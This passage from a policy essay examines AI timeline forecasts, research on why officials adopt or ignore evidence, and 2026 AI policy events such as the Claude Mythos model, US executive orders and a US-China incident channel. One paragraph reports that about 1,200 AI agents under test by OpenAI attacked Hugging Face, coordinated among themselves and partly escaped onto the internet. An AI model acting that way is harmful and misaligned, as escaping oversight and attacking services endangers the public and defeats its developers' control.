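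Todd chose which forecasts to include, which could have made the pattern look neater than it was, although anyone can check the numbers. A more serious limitation is that the errors may not have been independent. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd wasn't sure this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says this is a big reason his earlier forecasts were too slow, and that he had corrected for it by the end of 2025. If other forecasters reasoned the same way, their many misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem.

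Most people correctly expected AI to have little effect on total employment or economic output by now. Forecasters have not always revised their timelines in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) describes how three researchers at AI Futures, the group behind a well-known scenario of very fast progress, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025. Two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026.

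For longer forecasts, officials can turn to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June. The institute asked about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defined as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks.
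- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's forecasters would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

One of the survey's shorter-term forecasts nearly came true before the survey closed. The experts expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Eighteen days after it opened, a new measurement put Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

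### Preparing when forecasts run late

If an international inspection system took ten years to negotiate and build, officials who wanted it ready by the experts' median year would start in 2040. But the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance (25% of 80%) that AGI will have arrived by 2039, before the work began. If the experts' forecasts are again too late, the chance is higher. Officials who started now would have the system ready in 2036.

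If the government starts early, it may pay for inspectors years before it needs them or design the system around technology that goes out of date. It could begin with the slow steps that will be useful in any case, such as agreeing on definitions and training staff, and buy the expensive equipment later. It shouldn't simply halve every forecast, since some forecasters have already adjusted theirs and the fast trend might not last.

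The forecasting record is a poor reason for governments to delay, because recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, which leaves less time to prepare. The record does give some support to the view that nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive.

### Why good forecasters may give poor policy advice

In Todd's scoring, company leaders judged the speed of progress best, but they also have the largest financial stake in what governments do. Their advantage was that they could see unreleased models and decide when to release them. Superforecasters mostly have no such financial stake, but they did much worse. An official who listens to only one of these groups is therefore relying on people with either a large financial stake or a weaker forecasting record.

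Policy also requires conditional predictions, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is less clear how well they do on conditional questions.

Most policy questions are conditional, such as whether requiring a licence for the largest models would reduce serious accidents. To answer that, an adviser has to predict the number of accidents both with and without licences, and only one of those predictions can ever be checked. An excellent record of predicting benchmark scores therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster understands regulation.

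The employment forecasts show that an adviser who foresaw the jump in mathematics scores could still have been wrong about its economic effects, for example by expecting mass unemployment within months. Predicting the effects of a licence would also require knowing how companies might get round it, whether the regulator could hire enough staff, and how a rival country would respond.

Even a reliable estimate of the risk wouldn't settle the choice between racing and slowing down, because the minister in the earlier example also had to judge how bad a failed race would be.

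## Why governments take some expert advice and leave the rest

A minister can get sound advice from an adviser with no conflicts of interest and an excellent forecasting record, and still not act on it. Political scientists usually study such cases by reconstructing a decision years later, as Adler did for missile defence. Economists have also run experiments on officials, mostly in local government, where there are enough officials to compare those who received the evidence with those who didn't.

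### Mayors, cities and reminder letters

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the larger one, they took 1,818 mayors attending a convention in 2016 and invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on tax collection. A presenter described studies in which reminder letters had persuaded more people to pay their taxes. The other 937 got no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned officials in each municipality and asked whether it sent such letters.

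About 32% of the municipalities in the uninvited group adopted the letters. Attending the session raised that share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the gain across everyone invited was about four points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the mayors might also have adopted the letters if somebody had recommended them without showing any evidence.

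The smaller experiment tested whether officials wanted research. In it, 764 officials, mostly mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could trade them for the results of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most then moved their estimates towards the study's result, though about a quarter didn't change them.

So some officials fail to use good evidence because nobody has shown it to them, but American cities have also ignored evidence they helped to produce. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that tests small changes to official letters and emails. The changes were cheap, the cities had approved them, and the results came from their own residents. Even so, the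 cities kept using the new version after only 27% of the trials.

The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a clearly positive result and 25% of those that had a negative one. Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. When a trial altered an existing letter or email, the city kept the change in 14 of 21 cases. When a trial introduced a new message, the city kept it in only 6 of 52. Academics and staff of units that run such trials had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between these two adoption rates, but the actual gap was 55.

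The cities got about a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting every change that worked, and DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the shortfall mostly to inertia. Rewording a letter that a city already sends takes almost no effort, but a new letter goes out again only if somebody decides to send it. City staff said it would help most if their leaders made the change a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful kinds of help.

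### How officials read the evidence

Officials who do read a study may still misjudge it. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. They estimated how much a school programme would raise enrolment, looked at some invented study results and then estimated again. A simple formula describes the revision:

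new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the weight a person gives to the study. The people in this survey used a larger *k* for good news than for bad. Suppose it is 0.5 for good news and 0.3 for bad, and that two officials each expect a gain of 5 points. One reads a study that found 7 and moves up to 6, while the other reads a study that found 3 and moves down to 4.4. Their average estimate rises to 5.2, even though the two findings average 5.

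People in the survey also paid too little attention to how precise a study was. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an unbiased reader with the same starting beliefs would, and to be too confident in that estimate. Researchers were no less biased than policymakers. Giving people a study's sample size helped more than giving them a confidence interval, the range in which the true effect probably lies.

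Hjort and colleagues looked for a preference for good news among the Brazilian officials but found none, so this preference may depend on the setting. It would be harmful in AI policy. In the earlier example of a minister choosing between a race and a slowdown, the worst errors came from tests that wrongly indicated AI was easy to make safe. A minister who gave extra weight to good news would believe those tests too readily.

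### From reminder letters to national strategy

Unlike a reminder letter, which costs little and upsets hardly anyone, a national AI strategy can cost companies a great deal, has organised opponents and may fail if a rival country doesn't cooperate. Hjort and colleagues warn that mayors may not respond the same way to research on expensive or controversial policies. The 10-percentage-point effect of a 45-minute briefing on mayors therefore shouldn't be expected to carry over to a president deciding whether to sign a treaty.

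DellaVigna and colleagues list one study that comes closer to national strategy. Wang and Yang examined 633 policies that Chinese ministries first tried in some regions, including carbon trading and insurance against farming disasters, and found that 54% became national policy. That is twice the adoption rate for the American letters and emails, so bigger decisions aren't always harder to influence. But a ministry that runs a regional trial probably already favors the policy.

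Two of the findings probably apply to heads of government. Officials find it easier to adopt something their existing staff and procedures can handle, and better evidence has little effect when no senior official has made the subject a priority. A president also has far more subjects competing for attention than a city's finance department does.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon studied how subjects get a government's attention in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that flow more or less separately:

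- problems, the conditions that officials have come to believe they should do something about, often after a disaster or an alarming set of figures
- policies, the proposals that specialists circulate, criticise and rework, sometimes for many years
- politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel, pressure from organised groups and the public mood

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes officials ready to act. Somebody then has to connect the problem to a proposal that is politically feasible at the time. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. In his account, the solution often exists before the problem, and its supporters have been waiting for a problem to attach it to. The ABM Treaty fits this fairly well, since the arms controllers had published their main proposals by 1960 and Nixon needed a diplomatic success ten years later.

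Policy windows also close quickly. The public loses interest, a sympathetic official leaves, or officials take a small step and feel they have dealt with the matter.

The model is easy to apply in hindsight, because almost every law follows some problem, some proposal and some change of mood. It explains more when there is evidence that officials themselves connected the three, or when one of them is missing and no law follows.

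### Claude Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In early 2026 the Trump administration was still largely leaving AI companies alone. Then Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company called it too dangerous to release publicly and gave access only to a limited group. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it by April.

Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI safety on 21 May. Mythos had partly inspired the order, according to Claire Cameron (*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). He postponed the ceremony a few hours before it was to start (The Washington Times, 2026), saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of the text. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly just called him (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*,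 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the delay to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive (*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*).

Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a narrower version. It asks developers to let the government examine new models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before wider release. It also creates a clearinghouse to help agencies, AI companies and operators of power grids and hospitals find and fix software flaws. Agencies had until 1 August to work out the details of the early-access scheme (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The scheme is voluntary, and the order forbids interpreting it as a licensing requirement.

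All three of Kingdon's streams are present here. Mythos made AI-assisted hacking an urgent problem. The proposal was close to something officials already did, like better wording for a letter that a city already sends. Elmgren and Koh note that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had agreements with the main American developers to evaluate models before release. Politics nearly stopped the order. *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes months of reported debate within the administration, with national security concerns on one side.

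The evidence that Mythos led to the order is fairly good. Reporters made the connection at the time, and the order focuses on the danger that Mythos had made more obvious. Elmgren and Koh write a little more cautiously that the model's limited release "appears to have prompted" the change.

It is harder to say whether experts persuaded anybody. Many had recommended testing before release for years, but this administration took little notice before a new model frightened it. Hardly anyone can use that model, though, so somebody had to explain to officials what it could do. Anthropic's researchers and the British testers did that, so experts helped to define the problem as well as the solution.

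### Two incidents and the September agreement

The evidence is weaker for the two other AI events that commentators connect with policy in 2026. The first is the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), dates the attack to 8 to 13 July and reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had built. Roughly 700 of them got out onto the internet. The attack came five weeks after Trump signed the June order, so it can't have caused the order. It could have affected the early-access scheme, which agencies were still designing, but the only evidence for that is the timing.

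The second event happened in the spring, during the American war with Iran. CNN made it public on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which made it look like any other. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond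 to its questions.

| Event | Policy step that followed | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Claude Mythos, by April | Executive order planned for 21 May; narrower one signed on 2 June | Fairly good; reporters described Mythos as part of the inspiration, and the order addresses the same danger |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 8–13 July | US-China dialogue and incident channel, announced 25–26 September | Timing only |
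| Misread Chinese ship, spring; public on 18 September | The same agreement; then a statement in November on human involvement in military decisions | Timing, and some similarity of subject |

Huxiu's commentary notes that CNN published on 18 September, American and Chinese negotiators talked for eight hours in New York on 20 September, and the agreement came out by 26 September. The writer clearly suspects a connection but acknowledges that neither government has linked the events.

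But the two governments had been planning AI talks since May. CNN's story may have added urgency, but it can't be the reason they were meeting. The incident itself could have mattered before the story ran, because the American military had known about it since the spring.

The measures the governments chose also don't fit the ship incident very well. A quick call to Beijing might have calmed things down after a boarding, but the mistake came from within American intelligence. Schuler notes CNN's finding that the armed forces and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information produced by AI. Such a standard would address the cause more directly. The November principle that a human should be involved in military decisions wouldn't have prevented the mistake either, because an analyst had asked the question and other people had acted on the answer. Kingdon would not have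 been surprised that governments chose these measures, since an incident channel and human control were the proposals already in circulation.

Public alarm may have mattered more than either event. In the weeks before the summit, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX then called for stricter regulation. Trump dismissed the fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media called Anthropic's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Both governments had softened their language by the time they announced the dialogue.

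American domestic policy changed much less. On 29 September Trump signed another executive order after a White House summit with technology executives. Its best-known provision made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The executives signed a separate accord, and the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The alarm had put AI at the top of the agenda but had not produced the stricter regulation that the company heads had asked for.

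### Did rivalry sideline the experts?

Daniel Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (2025) offered an explanation for such outcomes before any of this happened. Kalish used Haas's theory of epistemic communities to examine why AI safety experts had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish found that the experts had many of the features of an epistemic community but that competition between the two powers limited what they could achieve. The Biden administration was receptive to safety regulation until political divisions and pressure to deregulate grew. China's government supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a place in its institutions, but it put ideological conformity and national security first.

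Much of what happened in 2026 supports this argument. Trump withdrew the May order amid worries about competitiveness. When American and Chinese officials met in September, the US trade representative kept chip export controls off the agenda. Twelve days earlier, American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models.

But rivalry didn't block all expert advice that year. The administration asked for early access to new models, and the two rivals set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel. Perhaps rivalry leads governments to reject only the advice that would lose them an advantage. Licences and verified limits on development would do so, while voluntary testing and a hotline would not.

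That fits the evidence better, although measures that impose little burden also succeed for reasons unrelated to China. Technology leaders lobbied against the May order, and a company that dislikes a rule can easily present its own interest as the national one. A better test would be a measure that slowed American companies in their race with Chinese ones. The NSA's reported request for a pause in AI research on cryptography comes close, and it is evidence against the idea that competitiveness always prevails. But rivalry was also a reason for the pause, because of the fear of Chinese theft.

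Shared fear is a simpler explanation for the cooperation. Elmgren and Koh report that Mythos also greatly worried the Chinese experts they deal with. Two governments that fear the same hackers or the same runaway system can cooperate without experts persuading either of them. Realists would expect this, so the September agreement doesn't refute Kalish.

If experts had persuaded the governments, the agreement would probably show signs of it, such as a definition they had drafted or a demanding commitment that only they had asked for. The published text contains neither. Fear seems to explain why the governments acted in 2026 and not two years earlier. Expert work may have had more influence on what the governments did than on when they acted, since frightened governments can also build AI faster or cut off contact.

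Kalish also asked about lasting influence, which it is too early to judge. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, but a treaty like the one on missile defences is harder to leave.

### What makes a proposal usable

The opportunities to influence policy in 2026 were too short for anyone to research and write a new proposal. Trump's advisers had 12 days between the postponed ceremony and the signing, and the US-China agreement was published eight days after CNN's story. Elmgren and Koh had published their design for an incident channel soon after the June order, so it was already available to officials in September.

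Proposals also move faster when existing institutions can carry them out. The two governments attached their AI dialogue to trade consultations that already had staff and a schedule, although Huxiu points out that the State Department would normally handle such a subject. The incident channel needed new staff and procedures, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio described it as still a concept. This is only one case, but it fits the pattern that DellaVigna and colleagues found in the American cities.

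A proposal has a better chance if someone inside government wants it. In those cities, departments adopted 33% of the changes if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there and 19% if that person had left. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible, since a new employee may not know the trial took place. The incident channel had an unusually powerful supporter in Bessent, who proposed it himself.

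Officials also care who recommends a policy and where the evidence comes from. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, asked 172 policymakers and aid staff to choose between pairs of imaginary school programmes. The policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it, and one that raised it by 6.4 points less if the evidence came from their own country. These are large differences, since a typical programme that pays families to send children to school raises enrolment by about 5 points. The choices were hypothetical, and the figure for local experts is statistically weak. Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials gave American studies as much weight as studies from developing countries, but the researchers did not offer them any Brazilian studies.

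A foreign test result or a UN report may therefore need a domestic expert to vouch for it. This is a problem for AI policy, because few countries have their own evidence on the most capable models. A government could get some by having its own staff repeat part of a British test. Even if the staff learned nothing new about the model, they could then vouch for the result.

Officials will probably cut a proposal down, so the researchers who write it should know which parts can work alone. For example, researchers might propose that developers submit each new model for testing, publish the results and obtain a licence. The tests would still produce information if officials removed the licence, but a licence without tests would mean very little. The June order kept a form of testing and ruled out licences. Testing is the better part to keep, provided that companies hand over their models.

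Proposals that change the least tend to be the easiest to adopt. Suppose a strict rule would prevent 50 units of harm but has a 10% chance of adoption when an opportunity for new policy arises, while a voluntary scheme would prevent 8 units and has a 70% chance. On average, the strict rule would prevent 5 units and the voluntary scheme 5.6, so the voluntary scheme is slightly better if officials will consider only one.

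The comparison changes if the first measure affects the next one. A voluntary scheme could give officials the staff and test results they need to write a strict rule later, which would make it worth much more than 5.6. It could also lead them to believe they have dealt with the problem. If the scheme passed and removed a 10% chance of getting the strict rule later, it would prevent 8 units of harm but lose an expected 5 from the strict rule, for a net gain of 3. The June order could still have either effect. It gives American agencies a reason to practise examining new models, but in September the administration chose another voluntary arrangement.
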